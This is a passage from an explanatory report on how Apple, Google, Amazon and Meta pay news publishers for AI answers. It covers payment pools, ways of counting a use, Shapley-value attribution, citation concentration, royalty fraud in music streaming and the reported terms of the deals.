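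This assumes that Apple pays out the whole pool. If the pool is only a limit on payments at a set price, which The Information's report also allows, the chain would get the lower amount in each case: $0.8 million in the quiet year, and $4 million if total use doubled while its own stayed level. These figures also assume that Apple would lower the price for everybody as payments neared the limit. If Apple instead paid the full price until the money ran out, a newspaper with a big story in December might get nothing for it.

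A guaranteed minimum limits how far a publisher's payment can fall. If Apple had promised the chain at least $5 million, the chain would get $5 million instead of $4 million when total use doubled. The contract would also have to specify whether Apple adds the extra $1 million to the pool or takes it from the other publishers' shares. Minimums can also use up the whole pool. Promising $5 million to each of the 21 named partners would cost $105 million, leaving nothing to divide by use.

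### Who bears the risks?

Siri AI may get little use, since it is in beta and works only on recent iPhones. A per-use rate puts that risk on publishers, who earn less when people ask fewer questions, while a flat fee or a pool paid out in full puts it on Apple. A publisher that doubts Siri AI will catch on therefore has good reason to prefer the pool to a per-use rate.

If the assistant becomes very popular, the arrangement favors Apple instead. Apple's cost stays fixed while the payment per use falls, so the publishers get no share of the growth unless Apple enlarges the pool. Under a multiyear contract, they may have to wait years to renegotiate.

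New partners also reduce existing partners' income unless the pool grows. Apple has said it will sign more publishers, and in the example it would have to raise the pool to $125 million to keep the chain's income from falling. A per-use rate gives the chain some protection if Siri AI uses the newcomers' articles in addition to the chain's, but if it uses them instead, the chain loses money under either arrangement.

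The risk publishers can do least about is a change in the software that finds and selects their articles. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which tested chatbots on the same BBC-reported news, suggests how much can depend on the system. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Much of the gap probably reflects the BBC's efforts to keep AI crawlers out, which would end under a licence, so an ordinary update to Siri AI might matter far less. But any such change would immediately affect the income of a publisher paid by use, while a flat fee would protect a publisher until renewal.

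### Apple chooses the sources and counts the uses

Apple decides which articles Siri AI draws on and keeps the count that determines what it owes for them. How much this should worry publishers depends on the contract. Under a per-use rate, Apple would save money whenever Siri AI used a free page instead of a licensed one, or answered from two articles when it could have used four. A pool paid out in full removes this incentive, because Apple's bill is the same whichever articles it picks.

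A guaranteed minimum can restore Apple's incentive to favor one publisher over others. When the chain has earned $4 million from the pool, Apple must add $1 million of its own. If Apple's software shifted 2 million uses to the chain from other publishers, the chain would have 10 million of the 200 million uses and would earn $5 million from the pool. Apple would save $1 million, and the other publishers would earn $1 million less. There is no evidence that Apple does or plans this, but publishers would have trouble noticing if it did.

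PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri* (2026) suggested that payment by use could show publishers how often an AI service relies on their reporting. Even if Apple shared those figures, publishers would need to know what U includes. If it includes the free web pages that Siri AI uses as well as articles from Apple's partners, part of the pool might go unpaid.

### What counts as one use?

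The choice of unit can change which publisher gets the most money, even when everyone agrees on the facts. To answer the earlier question about the Bank of England, Siri AI retrieved ten pages, read passages from five, drew on three, linked to two and got one tap. Suppose, as a hypothetical but plausible split, that three publishers supplied all the pages: a large general news site, a business newspaper and a small specialist site about central banks.

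| Unit of use | General site | Business newspaper | Specialist site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page retrieved (10) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Page whose passages the model read (5) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Page the answer drew on (3) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Source link shown (2) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Source link tapped (1) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Counting retrieved pages is easy, but it rewards publishers for having many pages on the same subject. The general site gets most of the money because it published six similar stories, none of which received a link. Counting the passages the model reads is better, although the model may not use most of them. Paying for the material the answer used is closest to what most people would consider fair, but that use is by far the hardest to measure.

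Anyone can see the links, but Apple decides how many fit on the screen, and somebody who hears an answer while driving may see none. Taps are a worse measure of value, because a publisher whose reporting answers the question completely gives the user little reason to tap. Taps are also rare. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people click a link inside an AI search summary on only about 1% of searches.

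Apple also has to decide how much each question counts. Suppose an answer about a school board in Indianapolis uses one article from The Indianapolis Star, while an answer about Congress uses ten articles from ten national publishers. If every article counts as one use, the ten publishers together get ten times as much as the Star. If every question has the same value, each of the ten gets a tenth as much as the Star. Counting questions equally would help local newspapers considerably, because they are often the only source for what they cover.

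### Wire copy and rewritten scoops

If Siri AI finds an AP story on another partner's site, paying AP seems fairer than paying the site. But Apple would then have to recognise the story as AP's, even after an editor has cut it or added local details. Apple could instead divide the payment equally among all the outlets that carried the story. If twenty carried it, AP would get a twentieth.

Dividing the money by outlet creates another problem when one company owns many outlets. If 200 of USA Today Co.'s sites and one independent newspaper carried the same story, an equal split by site would give the independent paper 1/201 of the money, while an equal split by company would give it half.

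Rewritten scoops are harder to trace because they may share no text with the original. Copyright protects a reporter's words but generally not the facts, so competitors can summarize a newspaper's six-month investigation within an hour of its publication. Siri AI might then use one of the summaries, particularly if it is shorter or outside a paywall. If Apple paid for each page retrieved, the money would go to the publisher of that summary. To pay the original newspaper, Apple would have to track individual facts across publishers.

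Mobius and colleagues, a group from Microsoft and several universities, built a prototype that does this. A language model breaks each article into "blocks" of a single fact or comment. The system merges blocks that mean the same thing and records which publishers carried each one and when. When the assistant answers a question, it cites the blocks, and the system looks up whom to pay.

The researchers tested it on 1,994 questions about the Iran war that people had put to a major search engine during one hour on 28 June 2026. The index covered 7,553 web pages from 1,375 publishers. On average, 22.4 publishers carried each cited block. The average was 35.1 for news and 5.6 for commentary.

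An equal split therefore gave established newsrooms a smaller share of the money for news blocks (about 38%) than for commentary (48%), because fewer outlets had copied their commentary. One established publisher ranked 29th under the equal split, with 0.62% of the pool. Paying only the first outlet to publish each block raised it to third, with 4.70%.

### How can anyone measure a source's contribution?

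One way to measure a source's value is to remove it and see whether the answer gets worse. This test fails when two sources contain the same information, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Both then appear worthless, even though removing both would ruin the answer.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging how much each source adds over every possible order in which the sources could arrive. Suppose an answer worth $12 needs two facts. Publishers A, B and C all carry the first fact, which A published first, and only D carries the second.

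In this example, each fact is worth $6, and the first source to arrive with a fact gets the full $6. A, B and C carry the same fact, and each arrives before the other two in a third of the possible orders, so each averages $2. D is the only source of its fact, so it always gets $6. This is the same as dividing the money for each fact equally among the publishers that carry it.

If a partial answer is worth nothing, the publisher that completes the answer gets the whole $12 in each possible order. D completes it in 18 of the 24 orders and A, B and C in two each, so on average D gets $9 and the others $1 each. Paying only the first to publish would give A and D $6 each and leave B and C with nothing. Mobius and colleagues showed that this rule also gives a Shapley value, assuming a copy adds nothing.

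The method does not settle what is fair, then. Somebody still has to decide whether to reward having a fact, finding it first or being hard to replace, and the choice affects real publishers:

| Result in the Iran war test | Equal split | First to publish | Completes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share going to established newsrooms | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% | 49.6% |
| Share going to the top ten publishers | 23.2% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
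| Contributing publishers paid nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

Paying the first to publish helps original reporting, but more than a third of the publishers that contributed would get nothing and would have little reason to join. This method also depends on accurate timestamps, and only a third of the established newsrooms' pages had an exact time. One specialist site rose from 95th place to fourth, probably because its timestamps made its stories look earlier than they were. Publishing first also doesn't prove that an outlet found the story, since two newsrooms can work on it independently.

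Without the shared index, when the researchers looked only at the pages retrieved for each question, 86.2% of cited blocks seemed to come from a single publisher, and all three rules produced nearly the same payments. This may be the most useful result for Apple, because a company that keeps only a log of the pages it retrieved can't reward scoops, even if it has promised to in its contracts. But the test covered a single, heavily reported event, so copying may be less common in everyday news.

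Exact Shapley calculations can take a lot of computing. Ten sources have 1,024 possible combinations and twenty have more than a million, and the simplest approach has a language model write and grade a new answer for each. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) instead split the finished answer into key points, ask a model how well each source supports each point, and do the rest with arithmetic. They tested this method on 295 questions from three standard collections, with six candidate sources per question. It used less than 6% of the computing of the full method, and its results agreed well with people's judgments about which sources were relevant.

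The test questions were not about current news, and the approach still relies on a language model's judgment. Patel and colleagues found that a model grading whole answers gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same thing to human readers. Their method avoids grading whole answers, but it did better when the relevant sources came first in the list, so they shuffled the order. A publisher might reasonably object if its article's place in the list reduced its payment.

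*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) compared simpler rules with the Shapley value on summaries of Amazon product reviews, using 24 products, two questions about each and eight reviews per question. Giving every retrieved review the same amount differed from the Shapley value by more than 150% on average, and weighting reviews by their relevance to the question differed by more than 30%. These differences are errors only if one accepts the Shapley value as the right answer. Still, paying the same amount for every retrieved page is clearly flawed, because it pays for pages that contributed nothing.

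### Would a few publishers get most of the money?

AI search tools already favour some news sources heavily, but how heavily depends on the company. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the top 20 news sources received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. If both OpenAI and Perplexity had paid by citation, a publisher outside the top 20 would have had a much better chance of being paid by Perplexity.

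Other studies measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every source is cited equally often and approaches 1 when one source gets nearly all the citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search tools with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and found a high coefficient, 0.68, for websites of all kinds. Ordinary search is also concentrated, and *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search tools spread their citations slightly more evenly than traditional search engines did. None of these studies included Siri AI, and Apple's pool covers only publishers that Apple has signed.

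Music streaming services have been dividing pools by use for longer. Most put the artists' share of subscription revenue into one pool and split it according to each artist's share of all plays, which is the P × uᵢ / U formula. Heavy listeners therefore affect the split more than light listeners who pay the same subscription. The main alternative, user-centric payment, divides each subscriber's money only among the artists that person played.

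For Siri AI, the difference could be large. Suppose one user asks 95 questions about national politics and another asks five about Indianapolis, and Siri AI answers each question from a single article. An ordinary pool would give the Indianapolis newspaper 5% of the money. If Apple set aside the same amount for each user, the newspaper would get half.

In *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023) conclude that strong arguments support the user-centric method, and they describe an empirical study in which it reduced the dominance of superstars. Other economists have defended the ordinary pool and shown that it can suit both artists and platforms. The user-centric method would again raise a privacy problem for Apple, which would have to link each use to a particular user, at least temporarily.

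### Fake listeners and the risk of fake questions

A pool also gives people a reason to fake usage. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, uploaded AI-generated songs to streaming services and had bots play them. He used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million in royalties, according to prosecutors quoted by Compton (2026) in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*. Smith was sentenced to 18 months in prison in October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

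Smith paid for the bots' subscriptions and still made a profit. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, $7 of it goes to artists, and an average subscriber plays 500 songs a month. Each play is then worth 1.4 cents. A bot that plays 5,000 songs a month brings in about $70 for a $10 subscription, and the extra $60 or so comes mostly from other artists' royalties. Under user-centric payment, the same bot could bring in at most $7.

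*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) proved that this weakness is built into the ordinary pool. It also showed that finding suspicious activity under such a pool is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

Yu (2026) is more optimistic in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*. In Yu's model, cheating pays only if a bot can play many more songs than a normal listener without being caught. With the numbers above, the break-even point is about 714 songs a month. Beyond that, fraud partly limits itself because every fake play lowers the value of all plays, including the cheat's own. But if bots could get away with 5,000 songs each, Yu's formula would still allow total plays to reach about 21 times the number of real ones.

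In practice, detected fraud has been much lower than that. *Stream manipulation* (2023), a study by France's public Centre national de la musique, reported that services had identified as fake 1.1% of French plays on Spotify, 1.6% on Qobuz and 2.6% on Deezer in 2021. These figures exclude any fraud the services missed. Apple Music was among the companies that could not or would not supply data. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) put fraud at 8% of all plays on the service in 2025, and at up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer removes the fake plays before it divides the money.

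Siri AI would be harder to cheat in some ways. Only publishers with a contract can collect, and a bot would have to submit a question that leads Siri AI to use the right publisher, which is harder than selecting a song. Apple's daily limits also cap what one account can do. But questions within those limits are free, so a cheat who already had the devices wouldn't need to pay for subscriptions.

Partners can increase their count more safely by publishing more versions of the same story. Mobius and colleagues tested a version of the equal split that gave weight to each article instead of each publisher. It moved more than 5% of the pool from other publishers to those that had filed many stories containing the same facts. Rules against bots wouldn't catch this tactic, because the articles and the questions would all be real.

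## How does Google pay publishers for AI answers?

Google has two AI-related programmes that pay publishers. The News AI pilot pays news publications to supply material for AI features inside Google News, the company's news app and website. The AI contribution pilot pays websites of many kinds when their pages help to produce an answer in Gemini, Google's chatbot; AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results; or AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot.

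The AI contribution pilot, unlike the News AI pilot, resembles Apple's deals because it pays for material used to answer people's questions. Nothing Google has published suggests that a newspaper in the News AI pilot earns anything when an AI Overview draws on its stories, unless it has also joined the AI contribution pilot.

### The News AI pilot

Google launched the News AI pilot on 10 December 2025. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) presents it as part of an update to Google's partnerships "for the AI era". *Google announces AI deals with publishers* (Ponsford, 2025), an article in the British trade publication Press Gazette, quotes a Google statement naming nine partners: The Washington Post and The Washington Examiner in the United States, The Guardian in Britain, Der Spiegel in Germany, El País in Spain, Folha in Brazil, Infobae in Argentina,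 Kompas in Indonesia and The Times of India.

Five of the nine publish mainly in languages other than English. Only one of Apple's 21 named partners, The Chosun Daily, comes from a country where English is not a main language. Google was already paying publishers around the world when it began, which probably made it easier to start with a broader group.

The partners supply what Google calls enhanced or original content for three features. Schwartz (2026), in *Google News GAI Features*, describes them from a new Google help document ("GAI" stands for generative AI):

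- Story previews are AI-written overviews and key points from a publication's popular articles. They appear at the top of that publication's own page on the desktop version of Google News, with links to the full stories.
- Audio briefings are spoken, conversational summaries of the day's news in the Google News app. When a briefing uses a story from a partner, it can go into more depth and the app links to the article.
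- Multimedia article cards appear in the app's personalised feed and combine a story's main points with pictures and AI-generated infographics, under the publisher's branding.

Siri AI and AI Overviews combine several publishers' work in one answer, so someone has to decide how much each contributed. The News AI pilot mostly avoids this problem because the summary in a story preview appears on the page of the publisher whose journalism Google is using.

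By June 2026 the programme covered more than 200 publications, according to *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a statement by Erickson, the company's vice president for government affairs. The current figure is 400, which Google announced on 15 October in *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). Schwartz reports that the newer members include CNN, Axios, the Financial Times, Forbes and some local American newsrooms.

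Google's 400 and Apple's 21 are not directly comparable, because Google counts publications and Apple named companies, one of which, USA Today Co., has more than 200 newsrooms. The Washington Post, The Guardian, CNN and Axios take part in both Google's News AI pilot and Apple's deals.

### What is Google buying?

Google's description of what it pays for has changed over the year. At the launch, it said it was paying for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". An API would let a publisher's software send new articles directly to Google's, so Google would not have to wait for its crawler to find them. Ponsford noticed that Google avoided the word "licensing", which OpenAI and Microsoft had used for their deals.

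In June, Erickson used a similar phrase, "enhanced content rights and specialized delivery methods". But the help document that Schwartz found in December 2026 describes Google News as licensing the content behind its AI features. Google had left out the word "licensing" a year earlier.

The earlier wording suggests why Google might have been reluctant to say "licensing". A company that pays for "extended" rights can maintain that it already had the right to show headlines and short extracts for free and is paying only for something extra. "Licensing" sounds more like an admission that it needed permission. But Google may have used the word on its help page just because it is the ordinary term, and publishers would be unwise to read a legal concession into it.

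It is also unclear whether the payments cover training. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) summarises the programme as paying for the delivery and use of content "to develop new AI features". That could mean training a model on the articles, or only summarising them and testing whether readers like the summaries. Neither of Google's own descriptions mentions training.

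Google has not published payment amounts or a formula for the News AI pilot. A payment for rights and delivery sounds more like a flat fee than a per-use rate, since neither rights nor delivery depends on how many people listen to a briefing, but Google has not confirmed this.

Even if Google published a total, it would be hard to tell how much of the money was new. The pilot builds on Google News Showcase, a programme that began in 2020 and pays publishers to present their stories in Google News. Ponsford says Showcase had distributed at least $1 billion by the end of 2025, and that many people in the industry saw it as a way of buying goodwill. Erickson says it now has more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries. Google might have paid a newspaper already in Showcase separately for the AI features, or added them to the existing contract for little or nothing more.

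Google also has a programme only in Europe, Extended News Previews, which pays more than 5,500 European publications for showing their content in Search. Erickson states that this includes the AI features in Search. Some European publishers therefore already receive money connected with AI Overviews without having joined either pilot.

### Live news for Gemini

Google began paying for news in Gemini before either pilot. On 15 January 2025, it announced in *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results* that the Associated Press (AP) would deliver "a feed of real-time information" for the Gemini app. This was Google's first such deal with a news publisher, according to PBS's *Google signs deal with AP to deliver up-to-date news* (2025). AP had already supplied information for Google Search for years.

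Neither company disclosed the price. Google also declined to say whether Gemini would credit AP or link to its articles, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Partners With The AP To Gain Real Time Data*. Apple, by contrast, has said Siri AI's answers will include links, though the links don't always appear.

Google then made similar deals elsewhere. The Australian newswire AAP agreed in August 2025 to supply a feed for Gemini, and by December Google had added Yonhap in South Korea, Antara in Indonesia and Estadão in Brazil. Most of these suppliers are news agencies, which publish short factual reports around the clock and already have the technical means to send them to customers. Google can therefore get broad coverage of a country from one contract.

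AP's later agreement with Apple shows that the Google deal does not carry over to Siri AI, even though Apple's assistant runs on models built with Google's technology. Google licensed AP's news feed for its own app, and Apple had to make a separate agreement to use AP's reporting.

### How the AI contribution pilot works

The AI contribution pilot is much less public. Schwartz, who edits the search industry news site Search Engine Roundtable, first spotted it in April 2026 but could not open the help document, because Google shows it only to participants. In September the media trade site Digiday obtained a copy. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI*, reproduces parts of it, and Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, describe the programme for Digiday. From the two accounts,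 it works like this:

1. Google approaches a website and gives it access to the programme through Search Console, its free dashboard for site owners.
2. The owner accepts the terms and enters payment details.
3. Somebody asks a question in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, and Google's software produces an answer with the help of web pages.
4. Google judges whether any of the site's pages "contributes significantly" to that answer.
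5. If so, the site accrues earnings, which appear in Search Console as a monthly figure with some history.
6. Google transfers the money to the owner's bank account. The sum can differ from the figure on the dashboard because of tax or because some countries have a minimum payment.

Owners can cancel at any time in their Search Console settings, and they do not need lawyers to negotiate a contract. Davies and Guaglione found that the programme has appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones, and not needing lawyers may be one reason. They also report that the programme has spread far beyond news.

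The dashboard shows how much a site earned but not how the amount was calculated. An owner cannot see which articles earned the money, which questions they helped to answer or what Google paid for each contribution. One person quoted by Davies and Guaglione called it "quite black box".

This makes the monthly figure hard to interpret. If a gaming site earns $900 in July and $600 in August, people might have asked fewer questions about games, or a competitor might have published a better guide. Google might also have raised the standard for a significant contribution, or lowered what it pays for one. The dashboard would look the same in all four cases. Participants told The Information that their payments changed from month to month without explanation.

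Some publishers hope to learn from the payments what kind of content is valuable to Google's AI, so they can produce more of it. That will be difficult because the payment is a single total for the whole site. A publisher could double its output of game guides for a month and see whether its earnings rose, but it would not know whether the guides had caused the change.

Google is adding other figures to Search Console that show how often a site's pages appear in AI search features. Publishers can't use them to check their payments, because a page can appear as a link without earning anything.

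### What counts as a significant contribution?

Google pays only for pages that influence an answer while the model is writing it. According to the passage Schwartz quotes, Google does not pay for using web pages to "confirm facts" after the model has produced a response, or for adding links to them.

For the earlier question about the Bank of England, the model might base its explanation of the interest rate decision on a business newspaper's article. Google's software might then check the new rate against a general news site's report and add a link to that report. The business newspaper could earn money even if the answer doesn't link to it, while the general site would get a link but no payment. Google's rule separates payments from links, so a publisher can't estimate its earnings by counting how often Google cites it.

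The exclusion is awkward for news organisations because checking facts is a large part of what they do. Erickson says the pilot is for websites whose content contributes to the "freshness and factuality" of AI answers. Yet a newspaper would earn nothing if Google used its report to correct a false date after the model had written its answer, even though the correction would make the answer more factual.

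"Significantly" is even harder to define. Google has not said whether a page must supply half of an answer, a single essential fact or something in between. It also has not explained what happens when several pages contain the same information and the model could have answered without any one of them.

Participants have noticed that subjects with a devoted audience and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more, according to *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a Media Copilot article drafted with AI and edited by staff. This could be because Google pays more for sources that are difficult to replace. But the pattern would also appear if people asked Google's AI a lot of questions about anime, or if Google divided the same payment among fewer sites.

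If Google does reward scarcity, most breaking news would earn publishers little. In the test with questions about the Iran war, more than twenty publishers carried the average fact that the assistant cited, so few of them would have been hard to replace. A local newspaper that was the only one covering a school board would have a better chance of being paid, if users asked about that school board.

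Davies and Guaglione describe this as paying for value more than for raw use. The distinction is reasonable, since the earlier comparison of payment rules showed how poorly publishers can be rewarded when they are paid by the number of pages retrieved. But a publisher can't check a judgment of value without knowing how Google makes it, while an outsider could in principle check a count if the company shared its records.

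### How much has Google paid?

Nearly all the figures come from The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, which appeared in late September 2026 and relied on people familiar with the tests. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes its passages about payments. Google has not published any amounts.

| Participant | Reported payment | Who supplied the figure |
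|---|---|---|
| Several small and midsize blogs and websites | Less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue | People familiar with the payouts |
| One publisher that joined early | More than $1 million a year | People familiar with the programme |
| One publisher that joined a few months earlier | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far | The publisher itself |
| Smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months | People familiar with the programme |

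A small website that earns $2 million a year from advertising would get less than $2,000 from Google, or under 0.1%. The publisher whose payment was $50,000 to $60,000 told The Information that the money was not a large part of its business. The payment of more than $1 million is a larger share of its recipient's revenue, but The Information's sources did not say how large.

The figures became less accurate as other outlets repeated them. Schwartz's headline suggests that all of the roughly 100 publishers get 0.1% of advertising revenue, but the original sentence is about several small and midsize ones. Schwartz also writes in the article that one publisher had a $1 million deal but earned less than $1,000, whereas these were different publishers in the quoted passage. Abu-Fadel changes "less than" 0.1% to "roughly" 0.1%, a smaller change that makes the payments sound slightly higher than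 they were.

An average of these numbers would be unreliable because they cover only a few of the roughly 100 participants, and The Information did not choose those participants at random. A publisher with an unusually large or small payment has more reason to mention it to a reporter than one with an ordinary payment.

The figures also cover different periods. If "a few months" means three, $50,000 to $60,000 is equivalent to $200,000 to $240,000 a year, or $100,000 to $120,000 if it means six. The $1 million figure must be a projection from a shorter period, because Google had been running the test for less than a year.

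Even a correct average might be misleading. If one participant earned $1 million a year and the other 99 earned $2,000 each, the average would be about $12,000, six times what almost everyone received. The median payment, or the payments to sites of similar size and subject, would be more useful to a website deciding whether to join, but neither is public.

The reported figures mainly show that payments vary enormously. At least one publisher earns $1 million a year, or about $2,700 a day, which is more than some small sites earned in several months. Part of that gap must come from the size of the sites. The rest could come from their subjects, the quality of their pages or how Google sets payments, but the figures do not separate these factors.

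### Legal cover or an early test?

Davies and Guaglione report that critics see the programme more as "a legal fig leaf" than a meaningful payout. Their suspicion is understandable. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, is suing Google over AI Overviews, and British and European regulators have also taken up the issue. Google therefore benefits from being able to say that it pays websites for AI answers, even if most of the payments are tiny.

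Google told Digiday that the programme is an early-stage pilot for learning how best to reward high-quality content, and that the payments are in addition to the traffic and tools it already provides. This implies that the payments should be judged together with the traffic, which will not convince publishers who think AI answers reduce the number of visitors they get.

The small payments fit both explanations. A company that wanted legal cover would have no reason to pay more than necessary, while a company testing a new system would probably start with small sums and few participants. The unexplained month-to-month changes could mean Google is trying different methods. The payment of more than $1 million a year to one publisher is harder to explain if the program is only legal cover, but that is still a trivial expense for Google.

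The two motives are also compatible. Google's engineers may want to know which pages improve an answer, and its lawyers may welcome a programme they can cite. Google could weaken the critics' case by publishing its method and opening the programme to any site that wants to join, but so far it has done neither.

The pilot could even weaken Google's legal position instead of protecting it. If Google can identify the pages that contribute significantly to an answer and put a price on them, it will find it harder to argue that such payments are impractical. Publishers outside the programme could reasonably ask why Google uses their pages without paying.

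An executive at one participating publisher complained to The Information that Google seemed to be testing an arrangement in which it alone decides what the articles it uses are worth. This objection would apply even if the payments were much larger, because the publisher has no say in the price.

### How do Google's terms compare with Apple's?

The table compares Apple's deals with the AI contribution pilot because they have the same basic aim. The last column covers the News AI pilot because some of Apple's partners also belong to it.

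| | Apple's Siri AI deals | Google's AI contribution pilot | Google's News AI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | News publishers that sign with Apple; 21 companies named | Websites of many kinds that Google approaches; about 100 reported | News publications that sign with Google; 400 |
| What triggers payment | Reportedly, Apple's use of a publisher's content | Google's judgment that a page contributed significantly to an answer | Rights to content and its delivery; no published link to use |
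| Is the budget fixed? | Reportedly a pool that Apple has set aside | Unknown | Unknown |
| What publishers can see | Apple has announced nothing | Monthly earnings and the status of payments, without the calculation | Google has announced nothing |
| Leaving | Possible, according to one weak report | Possible at any time | Unknown |

#### Who may join

Neither company accepts every publisher. Apple has concentrated on established news organisations, while Google's contribution pilot also includes sites about other subjects, such as games. This is probably because Apple set out to improve how Siri AI handles news, whereas Google's AI has to answer questions about everything people search for.

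#### What triggers payment

Google's payment trigger is better documented than Apple's. Google has a written definition that participants have seen, though it is vague. Apple's contracts may well define use more precisely, but nobody outside the deals can tell.

A publisher could do well under one system and badly under the other. For example, Siri AI and Gemini might both use a national newspaper's routine political coverage thousands of times a day. If Apple counts each use, the newspaper could earn a large share of Apple's pool. If Google decides that twenty other newspapers could have supplied the same facts, it might pay very little. A specialist site with the only good explanation of an obscure tax rule could earn little from Apple because the explanation is rarely used, but more from Google because no other site could have supplied it.

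#### Is the budget fixed?

If Google has no fixed budget, every contribution it judges significant costs it more money, which gives it a financial reason to set a high standard. Apple has no such reason if it pays out a fixed pool in full. A fixed budget would remove Google's reason too, but participants would then compete for the same money. Google hasn't told participants whether its budget is fixed.

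#### What publishers can see

The evidence so far suggests that Google's participants see more information than Apple has promised its partners, though a monthly total is a low standard. Apple's larger partners may have privately negotiated for detailed reports. Small websites that accept Google's standard terms cannot negotiate for them, and are also less likely to have staff who could analyse the data.

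#### What refusal costs

Declining payment does not opt a publisher out of AI answers. Google and Apple both include ordinary web pages by default, so if a publisher ignores the contribution pilot or fails to reach a deal with Apple, its public articles can still appear in their answers, but the publisher won't be paid for them.

To keep its work out of AI answers, a publisher has to use the companies' controls. Apple's is the "nosnippet" tag, which also removes a page's description from Apple's search results. Google has begun testing a switch in Search Console for its AI search features. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out gets no visits or appearances from AI Overviews and AI Mode, but opting out does not lower its ranking in ordinary results.

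The switch covers only Search, so a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of answers in the Gemini app needs a separate control called Google-Extended. Erickson says this control governs both the training of future Gemini models and the use of articles to ground the app's answers. Apple lets publishers refuse training and still appear in Siri's answers, but a publisher that uses Google-Extended to refuse training also removes its articles from Gemini's answers, and would presumably give up whatever the contribution pilot might have paid for them.

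Unlike Apple's tag, Google's switch for Search leaves a publisher's ordinary listing intact. Refusing Google may still hurt a publisher more, because most publishers get far more readers from Google Search than from Siri. A publisher that opts out keeps its ranking, but AI Overviews appear above the ordinary links, so its link may sit below an AI answer that Google has written from its competitors' work.

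## What do the other AI companies pay?

Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity also pay news publishers, and Anthropic reportedly signed its first such deal in November 2026. The largest reported payments are about $50 million a year to one publisher. The lowest prices start at a tenth of a cent a page, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026), which summarises a guide from the advertising-software group Prebid. At that price, a website would have to sell 50 billion pages to earn $50 million. Few of the deals in between have a public price, and for most of them it isn't known how the payment is calculated.

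### Amazon and The New York Times

On 29 May 2025 Amazon agreed to license articles from The New York Times, its recipe service NYT Cooking and its sports site, The Athletic. Amazon can use the articles for grounding, with summaries and short excerpts shown in products such as its voice assistant, Alexa, and for training its own models, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, Press Gazette's running list of AI deals and lawsuits (Tobitt, 2026).

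The Wall Street Journal later reported a price of $20 million to $25 million a year. Tobitt calls this "nearly $1m" of the Times's 2024 revenue, but must have meant 1%, because the Times took in about $2.6 billion that year. Such a narrow range probably means a flat fee, though the contract could also include a small payment that varies with use.

### Meta keeps buying access

Meta made its first AI news deal in October 2024, with Reuters (Fischer, 2024, *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters*). The deal let Meta's chatbot use Reuters stories to answer questions about current events. Tobitt reported that Meta would compensate Reuters when the chatbot used its work. That suggests Meta pays by use, but Reuters said the terms were confidential.

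In December 2025 Meta signed seven more publishers: CNN, Fox News, Le Monde, People Inc., USA Today Co., The Daily Caller and The Washington Examiner. Meta said it wanted more real-time content for its assistant and would link to the publishers' sites. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, says the purpose is to incorporate the articles into Llama, Meta's language model, which could mean training the model on them as well as using them to ground its answers.

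Of the seven, only People Inc. has said much about how Meta pays. It gets a flat fee under what its chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, called a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", Davies reports.

News Corp followed in March 2026. The Journal reported that Meta would pay up to $50 million a year for at least three years for material from News Corp's American and British titles. According to a summary by Particle News, the two companies confirmed the deal but not the price, and the deal covers both chatbot answers and training. Meta could pay less than the maximum, and if the full amount depends on conditions, such as how much material News Corp delivers, the deal is only partly a flat fee.

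Two more deals came later in the year:

- In July Meta signed Newsmax, the conservative American broadcaster. MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026) reports that Meta can use current and archived stories both to answer users and to train its AI search tools.
- Condé Nast has also signed a multi-year agreement. Its departing chief executive, Roger Lynch, revealed it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people, according to two people who spoke to Davies. Neither the price nor the payment rule is known.

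Meta has a reason to keep signing publishers because it is taking its personal assistant, Muse, into new countries, and Davies points out that each country brings users who ask about local news, sport and politics. A flat fee suits Meta because it expects so many new users.

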